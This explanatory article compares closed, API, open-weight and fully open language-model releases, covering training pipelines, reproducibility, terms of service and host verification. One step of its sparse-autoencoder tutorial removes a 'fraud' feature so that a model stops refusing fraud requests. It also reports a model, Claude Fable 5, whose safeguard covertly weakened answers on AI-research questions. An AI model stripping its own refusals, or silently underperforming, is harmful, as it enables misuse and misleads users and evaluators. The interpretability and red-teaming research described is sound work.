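# Open-weight, open-source and free-to-use language models: what each lets outsiders inspect, retrain and reproduce

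## What makes up a language model and what can be released

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Repeating that step many times produces sentences, computer code or the answer to a question. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models. Developers differ widely in how much of a model they release, but people have called all of the following approaches "open". OpenAI lets anyone use ChatGPT for free but keeps the model behind it on its own servers. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have released whole models for download. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, also publishes the text it trained its models on and the code it used.

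The parts of a model that a developer releases determine what outsiders can check. Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is a useful example because nearly every part of it is public.

### Weights and next-token probabilities

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and, for simplicity, the vocabulary has only three tokens. The model computes a score for each token. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

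| Next token | Score | e to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 148.4 | 0.936 |
| a | 2 | 7.4 | 0.047 |
| located | 1 | 2.7 | 0.017 |

The software running the model then draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Real vocabularies are much larger. The vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models that OpenAI released in August 2025, has 201,088 tokens.

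The scores come from the weights, the numbers a model learned in training. The weights and the architecture (the fixed plan of which numbers multiply which) together determine the output probabilities. Olmo 3 has 7 billion weights in its smaller version and 32 billion in its larger one. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the activations, the intermediate values the model computes to get from a text to its scores, change with each text. Activations are lost unless someone running the model records them.

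Gradients are computed during training. For each token of the training text, the training program computes a loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.07 if that token is "Paris" and about 4.1 if it is "located". The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. For each of the three scores, this rate is the token's probability, minus one if the token is the right one. If "Paris" is right, the rates are −0.064, 0.047 and 0.017. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, so the score for "Paris" goes up a little and the other two go down.

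A person chatting with a model sees the chosen tokens and, with some providers, a few of the token probabilities. They need the weights to read activations or compute gradients, unless a provider does this for them.

### From web pages to a base model

Building a language model starts with collecting text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Filters removed spam and adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and whatever a classifier did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies cut that by two thirds, and removing near-copies and repeated passages brought it down to 9.7 billion. The team sorted these into 24 topics and 20 tiers of quality, then trained many tiny models on different blends to find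 good proportions. They also used each page's quality to set how often it appeared. In one illustration of the method, the worst 40% of a topic drops out and the best 5% appears seven times. The final mix contained 5.9 trillion tokens, about 76% from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code.

Ai2 published both the mix and the larger pool of cleaned text it was drawn from. Outsiders can therefore search for a particular sentence or test question to find out whether the model trained on it, and can see what text the team left out. The published mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, so they may differ slightly from the actual training data. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss* gives only a general description of its data, which outsiders cannot search: trillions of tokens of text "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge", filtered for harmful content,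 especially hazardous biology.

Next, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Nearly all current models use byte-pair encoding, which Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Data Mixture Inference*. The algorithm starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, merges that pair into a new token, and counts again. Once it has merged "th" and "e" into "the", it counts "the" as one token. When the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, the algorithm stops and outputs an ordered list of merges.

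That list reveals information about the mix of data the tokenizer was trained on. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, a pair that is very common in code and rare in prose. Hayase and colleagues used the order of the merges to estimate the share of each category of data. Let αᵢ be the unknown share of category i (English, Python and so on), and let cᵢ(p) be the number of times pair p occurs in a sample of that category after all the earlier merges. Each merge joins the most frequent pair, so if the tokenizer merged pair m next, then Σ αᵢcᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢcᵢ(p) for every rival pair p. A linear program finds the shares that least violate these inequalities across thousands of merges. On tokenizers that the team had trained on known mixtures, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude more accurate than those of simpler methods.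 For commercial tokenizers, the method estimated that 39% of the training data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English text and that roughly 60% of the data for GPT-3.5's was code.

Both of those models are closed, but providers often publish a closed model's tokenizer so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) points out that a vocabulary is less revealing without the order of the merges. The method also recovers the tokenizer's training text, which may not resemble the model's. Ai2 derived Olmo 3's tokenizer from an OpenAI one, so its merge list presumably reflects OpenAI's data more than Ai2's.

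Pretraining starts from random weights and repeats the cycle of predicting, measuring the loss and adjusting the weights over the whole data mix. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected material such as maths, code and question-and-answer text, the other on long documents. The three stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. The result is the base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may answer or it may write more questions.

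Outsiders can infer something about undisclosed training data from published weights alone. Each token has its own row of weights, and *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* reports about 936 rows in gpt-oss with unusually small values. The likely explanation is that those tokens never appeared in training, while a routine that steadily shrinks weights reduced their values. This is much weaker evidence than the data itself would provide.

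During training, the program also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. With a series of checkpoints, an outsider can see roughly when an ability appeared or when the model memorised a passage. Researchers have used Pythia, a suite of models from 2023, for this for years. On 30 November, *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) announced that Ai2 had released a new suite for similar work, with five fully open base models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights.

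A checkpoint is more useful if the developer includes the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each step, because others can then resume training from that point. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) did this with OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. It loaded the weights and optimizer state from the end of the first stage, then trained on the next stage's files in Ai2's original order, with some chunks of text replaced. A control model went through the later stages with the same settings. This method lets researchers change one thing in a model's training and see the effect, which they couldn't do by studying the final weights alone. Ai2 also makes a practical case for this openness in its *Olmo 3* announcement, arguing that many worthwhile changes have to be made before the final stage of the pipeline.

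### From base model to product

Post-training teaches the base model to answer prompts. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example conversations, with the same next-token loss as before. Many developers add preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to favour the better answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training adjusts the weights to favour higher-scoring answers. Post-training datasets are tiny compared with those used in pretraining. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 used 939,000 samples for supervised fine-tuning, 378,000 for DPO and about 30,000 for reinforcement learning.

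Each training stage produces a new set of weights, and a developer can publish all of them or only the last. If it publishes only the last, outsiders cannot tell which stage introduced a behavior. *Represented but misread* (2026) traces changes inside three families of models stage by stage, which is possible because the developers released a checkpoint after each one. The stages and their order vary. OLMo 2 went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, while Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, had reinforcement learning before DPO. For Olmo 3, Ai2 made separate "Think" and "Instruct" lines from one base model, plus an "RL-Zero" line that skips supervised fine-tuning. An open-weight release may omit even the base model. Ettinger and colleagues note that the Chinese company Alibaba has not released one for Qwen 3 32B.

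The last step is to build the model into a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models, such as GPT-5, from systems, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The provider usually puts a set of standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's words, and may run filters that block some requests and answers. It also chooses how to draw tokens from the probabilities. One common setting, the temperature, is a number that divides all the scores before they are converted into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the probability of "Paris" in the table above falls from 94% to 74%, although the weights stay the same.

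Someone who sees only the product's answers cannot separate these influences. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls this the credit assignment problem. Downloading the weights solves it for the model, because users can then run the model with their own prompt and settings. This does not test the product, so a researcher who examines DeepSeek's weights on a university computer learns nothing about the filters in DeepSeek's app.

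### The ladder of release

Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a seven-level scale adapted from work by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. The examples below are theirs, apart from Olmo 3 in the last row. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.

| Level | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
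| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API access | Send requests from their own code | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API access to fine-tuning | Also train the model further through the provider | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them anywhere | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within the licence | BigScience's BLOOM |
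| Fully open | The same, with no restrictions on use | Ai2's Olmo 3 |

The idea goes back to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which had six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. The newer scale drops staged release, which is a timetable. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, and a model released this way ends up as an ordinary download. The newer scale also splits API access into two levels, according to whether customers can fine-tune the model.

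BLOOM, a multilingual model that more than a thousand researchers built, ranks differently on the two scales. Solaiman counted it as fully open because all its components were available. Bengio and colleagues put it one level lower because its licence restricts use, though this restriction doesn't affect what outsiders can inspect. The 2026 scale runs in a single line from closed to open, but its top two levels differ in what the law allows, while the lower ones differ in what the developer releases.

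### Published, permitted, affordable

It is clearer to ask separately what the developer has published, what the licence permits, and how much the model costs to use, because the answers vary independently.

The developer's choice of what to publish determines what outsiders can find out, and the pipeline above roughly lists the items they could ask for. The seven levels don't distinguish all of these items. "Open-weight" applies whether or not a release includes the base model, and neither the tokenizer's merge list nor the optimizer state has a separate level.

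A model's licence determines what outsiders may do with its files. Meta's Llama models can be downloaded, but Bengio and colleagues write that they do not usually count as open source, because their licences are restrictive and Meta supplies code for running the models but not for training them. OLMo 2 has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI sets conditions on both the licence and the published materials, which is one reason people argue over the definition.

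Most users take "free" to mean free of charge, but price is a poor guide to whether a model is free in the other two senses. ChatGPT is free to try, but OpenAI does not release or sell its weights. Downloadable weights also cost nothing, but Solaiman warned early on that a download is of little use to someone whose hardware cannot run it. The larger gpt-oss model has about 120 billion weights, which would fill 240 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits each. OpenAI compressed most of them to 4.25 bits, and according to *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open weights models since GPT-2*, the model then fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes, and the smaller version on one with 16. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even with the same compression, holding them would take nineteen 80-gigabyte processors.

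Repeating the training costs far more. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 processors, or $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. That covers applying a recipe they had already worked out on smaller models, but not most of the research behind it.

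## Free-to-use models

Anyone may query a free-to-use model at no charge through a website or app, but the provider keeps the weights. Free software, by contrast, has a licence that lets users run, study, change and share the program, though a seller may still charge for a copy. People with a free ChatGPT account can use the model, but they can't study, change or share it.

Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, call OpenAI's strategy "freemium", meaning that a limited service is free and fuller access costs money. Developers can also pay to send requests through the API. The model is still closed, but the API gives them more control than the app does. They can write their own system prompt or leave it blank, and can often ask for a dated version of a model. OpenAI may train on what people type into ChatGPT unless they opt out, but it trains on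 API customers' text only if they opt in. A researcher who pastes an unpublished test into the free app may therefore be adding it to a later model's training data.

James Michaelov of MIT and nine colleagues examine what this means for research in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* They describe the credit assignment problem and two others, which they call versioning and information restriction.

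### Versioning: models change and disappear

A finding about a model is of little use to others if the model's name refers to something else a few months later. The classic evidence concerns models that are now long out of date. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. In the first results, GPT-4's accuracy on this test fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* brought these figures to a wide audience.

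But all 500 numbers in that test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". GPT-3.5 switched from "composite" to "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task, and that fine-tuning had changed the models' behaviour without reducing their capabilities.

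Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. On the mixed set, GPT-4 fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June result supports the critics, since it called about 99% of the numbers composite, which gives a score near 50% regardless of ability. Although its March score looks harder to explain as guessing, GPT-4 could have come close to it by calling numbers composite if they ended in an even digit or a 5, and prime otherwise. The new composites were a random sample of those between 1,000 and 20,000, and that rule correctly labels about two thirds of the composites in that range. If GPT-4 still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of the composites right, so the two tests probably agree.

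Nobody disputes that GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. This happened because the June version ignored the instruction to think step by step. The change caused problems for anyone whose software or experiment relied on that instruction, even if the model's underlying ability was intact.

Chen and colleagues could make the comparison because OpenAI offered both dated versions through its API. Dated names help, but outsiders have to trust that a name still refers to the same model. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that a dated GPT-4 version first tested in April 2024 did not match its earlier performance when tested again in March 2025. The paper suggests that OpenAI had changed the model, which nobody outside the company can check. Sometimes the provider announces the switch. According to *When Local Definitions Are Missing*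 (2026), requests for DeepSeek's V4 Flash have gone to V4.1 since 10 September 2026.

Providers also retire models. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), which tested whether models reason like partisan humans, had to drop three models for this reason. OpenAI withdrew o1-mini before data collection was complete, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Haiku during the study, and Google withdrew Gemini 1.5 Flash. Earlier papers had measured political bias in o1-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and nobody can now follow up those findings on the same models.

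Providers often retire the models that published research depends on. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) found 8,931 mentions of the 50 most-used models in abstracts published up to March 2026. In 42% of them, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out afterwards. GPT-5 is due to be retired on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release. The count leaves out papers that named only "ChatGPT", which are harder to reproduce because readers can't tell which model they used. In software engineering, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) judged only five of 69 studies using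 OpenAI's services fit for an attempted reproduction, and withdrawn models limited what could be repeated even in those.

Providers have a reason to retire old models, since every extra model costs money to keep running. When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it acknowledged that retirements limit research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic will keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least the life of the company. Anthropic made an exception to keep Opus 3 available, but has not promised the same for later models. So most retired Claude models will still exist, but outsiders won't be able to run them. Michaelov and colleagues know of no provider that lets users pick an exact version, commits to keeping it available and gives assurances that both promises hold.

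### Credit assignment: what produced the answer?

Outsiders who know the exact version of a model may still not know which part of the system caused a particular behavior. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a refusal, which may come from the model, a filter or the interface.

Most evaluators use the API, where they can automate their questions, while the public uses the app, which can give different answers. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' questions to the same versions of GPT through the API and ChatGPT, three times each. They left the API's system prompt empty and used fresh ChatGPT sessions without memory. With GPT-5.3, then the default for every account holder, answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API, and 37% of ChatGPT's answers contained emoji,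 compared with 1% of the API's. ChatGPT's answers included a request for more information from the patient 76% of the time, compared with 54% for the API's. With GPT-5.4, which only subscribers could use, such requests were less common in ChatGPT (52%) than through the API (77%). No fixed correction can therefore convert API results into ChatGPT results.

The medical content differed much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clinical concepts in GPT-5.3's answers overlapped by 0.62 between the API and ChatGPT, compared with 0.65 between repeated answers from the same source. An API test may therefore be a fair guide to which diagnoses and tests ChatGPT mentions, but a poor guide to how it talks to patients.

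Scores on harder questions can also differ between ChatGPT and the API. On the 137 materials science problems of *MaterialFigBENCH* (2026), GPT-4o got 33% right in ChatGPT and 26% through the API, while GPT-5 did better through the API. Chance or a change of model version may explain some of these differences, because the ChatGPT figures are based on one attempt per problem and the API runs came later.

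Providers occasionally deliberately hide changes to a model's answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page safety document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Until then, someone testing how well Fable 5 could help with AI research might have mistaken the safeguard's effects for a lack of ability.

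### Information restriction: only text comes out

Michaelov and colleagues show what researchers lose when they see only text, using a story about a camper who forgets her pillow and stuffs an old sweater with something else. Leaves would be an odd filling but would work, while water would not. A model whose text is consistent with the physical world should give "leaves" a higher probability than "water", even if its first choice is "clothes". A researcher with the weights can compare those two probabilities, but one with only the chat window would see "clothes" and learn nothing about the other two words.

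Asking a model directly is a poor substitute for reading its probabilities. A language model can't look up its own probabilities, so when a chatbot says it is 80% sure of a diagnosis, that figure may not match the probability it gave the answer. To test whether a model can write grammatically, linguists compare the probabilities it gives to a correct sentence and a slightly altered, incorrect one. Asking the model which sentence is correct instead tests whether it can answer questions about grammar, which favors larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Closed models are often of that kind, so asking may overstate how well they write grammatically.

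Some APIs return probabilities for only a few tokens, which may not include the ones a researcher needs. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both from the early 2020s, that lets users get the probability of whichever token they choose. They also know of no closed model that provides activations.

### What researchers can still conclude

Some conclusions hold despite all three problems. If a closed model does something once, that proves that some system can do it, whatever mixture of model, prompt and tools was responsible. A failure proves much less, because another prompt might have succeeded. Outsiders can also rely on solutions they can check, such as mathematical proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it or on whether the provider has since retired the model.

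The commercial product, including its hidden parts, is usually the right thing to study when researching how people use AI and how it affects them. This also applies to evidence of harm, where a single documented case can matter. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religion and did not recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism. Such a case can show that a danger exists but not how common it is, and outsiders can't measure that because they can't recreate the personalisation.

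One objection to avoiding closed models is that they are the most capable, so researchers who avoid them can't study the frontier. Michaelov and colleagues reply that closed models make the comparisons behind this claim unreliable, so researchers should not take it at face value or choose a closed model for its reported scores alone. This is a good answer for someone who needs a tool for labelling data or a subject for a general study of language models. It is weaker for someone who wants to know what the most advanced systems can do, since a closed model that completes a task no open-weight model has managed is informative even if nobody can explain the difference. Michaelov and colleagues allow for this with their exception for existence proofs, but the exception does not cover claims about why the closed model did better.

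Cost is another reason to use free products. Michaelov and colleagues suggest renting time on open-weight models from hosting companies, which they think resolves the versioning problem. But *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested eight such models through a commercial host in May and June 2026, and the host withdrew four of them on 15 July. Sarkar also could not prove which weights had produced the answers. The weights of a withdrawn model may still be available to download, but running them requires suitable hardware.

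### Terms of service and safe harbours

Research that is scientifically sound may still break the provider's rules. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025. The difficulty for researchers comes mostly from general prohibitions:

- OpenAI bars national security and intelligence uses without its approval, and Davidson and colleagues found no direct route for requesting it. It also bars classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, which is a common aim in computational social science.
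- Anthropic bars systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all restrict passing a chatbot off as human, which some psychology experiments require.

All five providers prohibit abuse of their platforms, which often includes attempts to get around safeguards. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms forbid independent tests of those safeguards, even tests meant to find and report weaknesses. They compared only the documents, so their comparison doesn't show how often providers enforce these rules. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, under ethical oversight.

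Longpre and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that they knew of accounts suspended by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how closely its pictures copied existing work. Their broader evidence that researchers are deterred comes from informal discussions among colleagues, and they acknowledge that it misses people who never started such research.

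Some researchers have asked AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under its terms of service, the US law against unauthorised computer access or the ban on circumventing copyright protections. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, offer an appeal and reinstate anyone it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would respect users' privacy, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

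The main worry about protecting researchers from lawsuits and account bans is that attackers would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what a person had done, judged afterwards and not at the company's sole discretion, so an attacker who broke the rules would not be protected. This works for lawsuits but is harder to apply to accounts, because a company has to decide in real time whether to block someone. For accounts, they suggest that universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers and answer for any misuse. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal charges, which matters most for tests that involve generating illegal images.

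OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the protection's exact scope remained unclear. Many researchers had meanwhile turned to Meta's Llama models, which they could test on their own machines without risking the loss of an account.

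## Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that outsiders can download and run in full. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* defines it more exactly as a model whose developer provides the complete weights and tokenizer, a full description of the architecture, and enough code to compute the probability of every possible next token after any input. A downloadable program that only returned text would not qualify, because its users would know no more about the model than people using a chat window. The definition sets no conditions on the licence, training data or training code.

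### The gap between open-weight and closed models

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The method finds the first date on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The highest-scoring open-weight model from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

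The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so it depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. These figures show no steady trend since 2024.

The gap also varies by skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model on the research institute Epoch AI's index of hacking skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored where closed models were six to seven months earlier. On Epoch's general index, the average gap is about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Someone who studies open weights is therefore studying roughly what the public could buy three to seven months ago. All of these comparisons leave out models that companies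 have built but not released, which may be further ahead.

### What a download makes possible

A downloaded model stays the same as long as someone keeps the files, which solves the versioning problem. The developer can still replace or remove the copy on its website, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model, and to keep a copy that they can pass on if the licence allows. Researchers should also report their hardware and software, since the same weights can produce slightly different numbers on different machines.

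With the weights, a researcher can also compute the probability of any text, including text the model would almost never write. They feed in the text and multiply the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. Suppose, as before, that the model gives "located" a probability of 0.017 after "The capital of France is". If it then gives "in" a probability of 0.8 and "Paris" 0.5, the phrase "located in Paris" has a probability of 0.017 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.007. Someone sampling answers would see the phrase about once in 150 tries, whereas the calculation takes one pass through the model.

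Calculating the probability of an exact reply is useful in safety testing, because a dangerous reply that appears once in a million conversations is very hard to find by sampling. But the calculation covers only one wording, and a dangerous reply can be worded in countless ways, so a low probability for one of them doesn't show that the model is safe.

### Reading and changing activations

Anyone running the model can also record its activations, the thousands of numbers that each layer of a large model produces for each token. Most of these numbers contribute to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that rewrites them as a combination of a few "features" from a much larger set. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person would recognise, such as French text or a request for help with a crime.

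Here is how it works in a toy case with two activations and three features, whose directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8):

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record the activations at one layer. Suppose that for one token they are (2, 2.3).
2. Score each feature. In this simplified version, the score is the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, which gives 2.0, 2.3 and 3.04.
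3. Set every score below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 2.5, only the feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) stays active.
4. Rebuild the activations from the active features. Here that gives 3.04 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.82, 2.43), which is close to the original.
5. Train the SAE by adjusting the directions and thresholds to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λk. Here x is the original list, x̂ is the rebuilt one, k is the number of active features, and λ sets how strongly the training favours using few of them. In the example, the squared error is about 0.05 and k is 1.
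6. Collect the texts on which a feature scores highest. If nearly all of them are requests for help with fraud, "fraud" is a reasonable first label.
7. Test the label by subtracting the feature's contribution from the activations and letting the model finish its computation. If the model used to refuse such requests and now answers them, the feature helped to cause the refusals.

The first six steps only read the activations, and a feature that is active during refusals might play no part in producing them. Supporting a causal claim requires changing the activations. Even then, the SAE may miss information that affects a real model's answer, because it doesn't rebuild the activations exactly. In the example, the rebuilt list differs from the original by (0.18, −0.13).

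Researchers who already know which concept they are looking for can use a simpler tool, the linear probe. They record activations for two labelled sets of texts, such as true and false statements, and fit a single direction that separates the two sets. Probes take much less compute to train than SAEs, but they can only find concepts that someone has thought to label.

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computing power, so it helps when a developer publishes them. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for every layer of five of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion weights. They also released transcoders, which predict the output of part of a layer from its input, and tools that span several layers. Researchers can combine these to follow a computation through the model. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* adds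 that every SAE for a base model has a version fine-tuned for the matching chat model, which makes it easier to study what post-training changed. People without the hardware can look at safety-relevant features of the largest chat model in a demo on the website Neuronpedia.

It is unclear how far to trust the explanations these tools produce. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given basic research on SAEs a lower priority. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety. They considered the idea that safety training changes what a model says without fully changing its internal representations, but they treat such accounts as hypotheses about the particular models and interventions tested. They want researchers to validate any internal indicator before using it to measure safety. Open weights make that possible because another team can repeat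 an intervention on the same model or try it on a different one.

Researchers can study an open-weight model without running it themselves. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) in the United States gives them free access to the internals of widely used models, and eDIF does the same in Europe. A researcher can use a software package called NNsight to specify which activations to read or change, and NDIF runs the experiment on its own machines. This gives a small university team much of what a download would, but only for the models the service hosts.

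### Hard cases

**Weights published only in compressed form.** OpenAI compressed most of the weights of gpt-oss before releasing them, but the model still counts as open-weight because anyone can compute its full output distribution. If a developer serves a more precise version to its own customers, the compressed download is still an open-weight model, but findings about it may not hold exactly for the version customers use, because compression changes the probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test in which a checker recomputes a model's tokens using the same random seed. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect four-bit compression of the weights.

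Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3 32B but not those of its base model. Qwen 3 32B is still an open-weight model, because the definition applies to each set of weights separately.

A model is open-weight if its developer has published the weights, even if the model is too large for a university to run. Kimi K2, a smaller predecessor of Kimi K3, needs at least 16 high-end processors for long inputs, according to Moonshot guidance cited in *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026). A university without the hardware can use NDIF if NDIF hosts the model, study a smaller model from the same family, or pay a commercial host. Some hosts return token probabilities, but a university that gets only text is in nearly the same position as a customer of a closed model.

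Many people use open-weight models through a commercial host. The weights are public, but these users have to trust that the host is running them, and running them properly.

### Do hosts serve the model they advertise?

Many companies can host the same open-weight model, and their services can differ. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 23 providers offering DeepSeek-V3.1 in late 2025. Listed prices varied less than speed, error handling or maximum input length. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that users complained of strange benchmark scores for Moonshot's K2 Thinking. Many of these came from wrong sampling settings, but Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own API and other hosts, so it published a set of checks for hosts, which take about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers.

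The most direct evidence comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, who compared hosts with the weights Meta had published for four Llama models. They sent the same prompts to both and collected about ten answers per prompt. They then measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both had the same character. If a host runs the reference model, an answer from the host should resemble a reference answer as closely, on average, as two reference answers resemble each other. The distance between the two sources is

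average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the host − 2 × average similarity between them.

Suppose every answer is one word, and two answers either match or don't. The reference's answer is "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the host's is each half the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.68, two host answers with probability 0.5, and a reference answer and a host answer with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the host's percentages matched the reference's. The test checks whether the measured distance is larger than chance would be expected to produce between two samples from the same source.

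In the summer of 2024, 11 of the 31 hosted models differed from Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. The 11 were all four of Perplexity's models, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Some differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Azure, Deepinfra, Anyscale and Together passed every test. The team disclosed that Liang had co-founded Together, and no host saw the results before publication.

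These results show that the hosts' answers differed, but not why. A host that adds its own system prompt could also fail the test, even if it runs the right weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, put added system prompts in front of five unaltered models and found that Gao and colleagues' test wrongly rejected them 67% of the time. A rival test, which ranks a host's answers among answers from a local copy, did so 53% of the time. Wang and colleagues instead offered the models several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and recorded how often each model picked each one. System prompts rarely change that choice, so wrong rejections fell to 7%. The method also distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, though no model had more than 14 billion weights.

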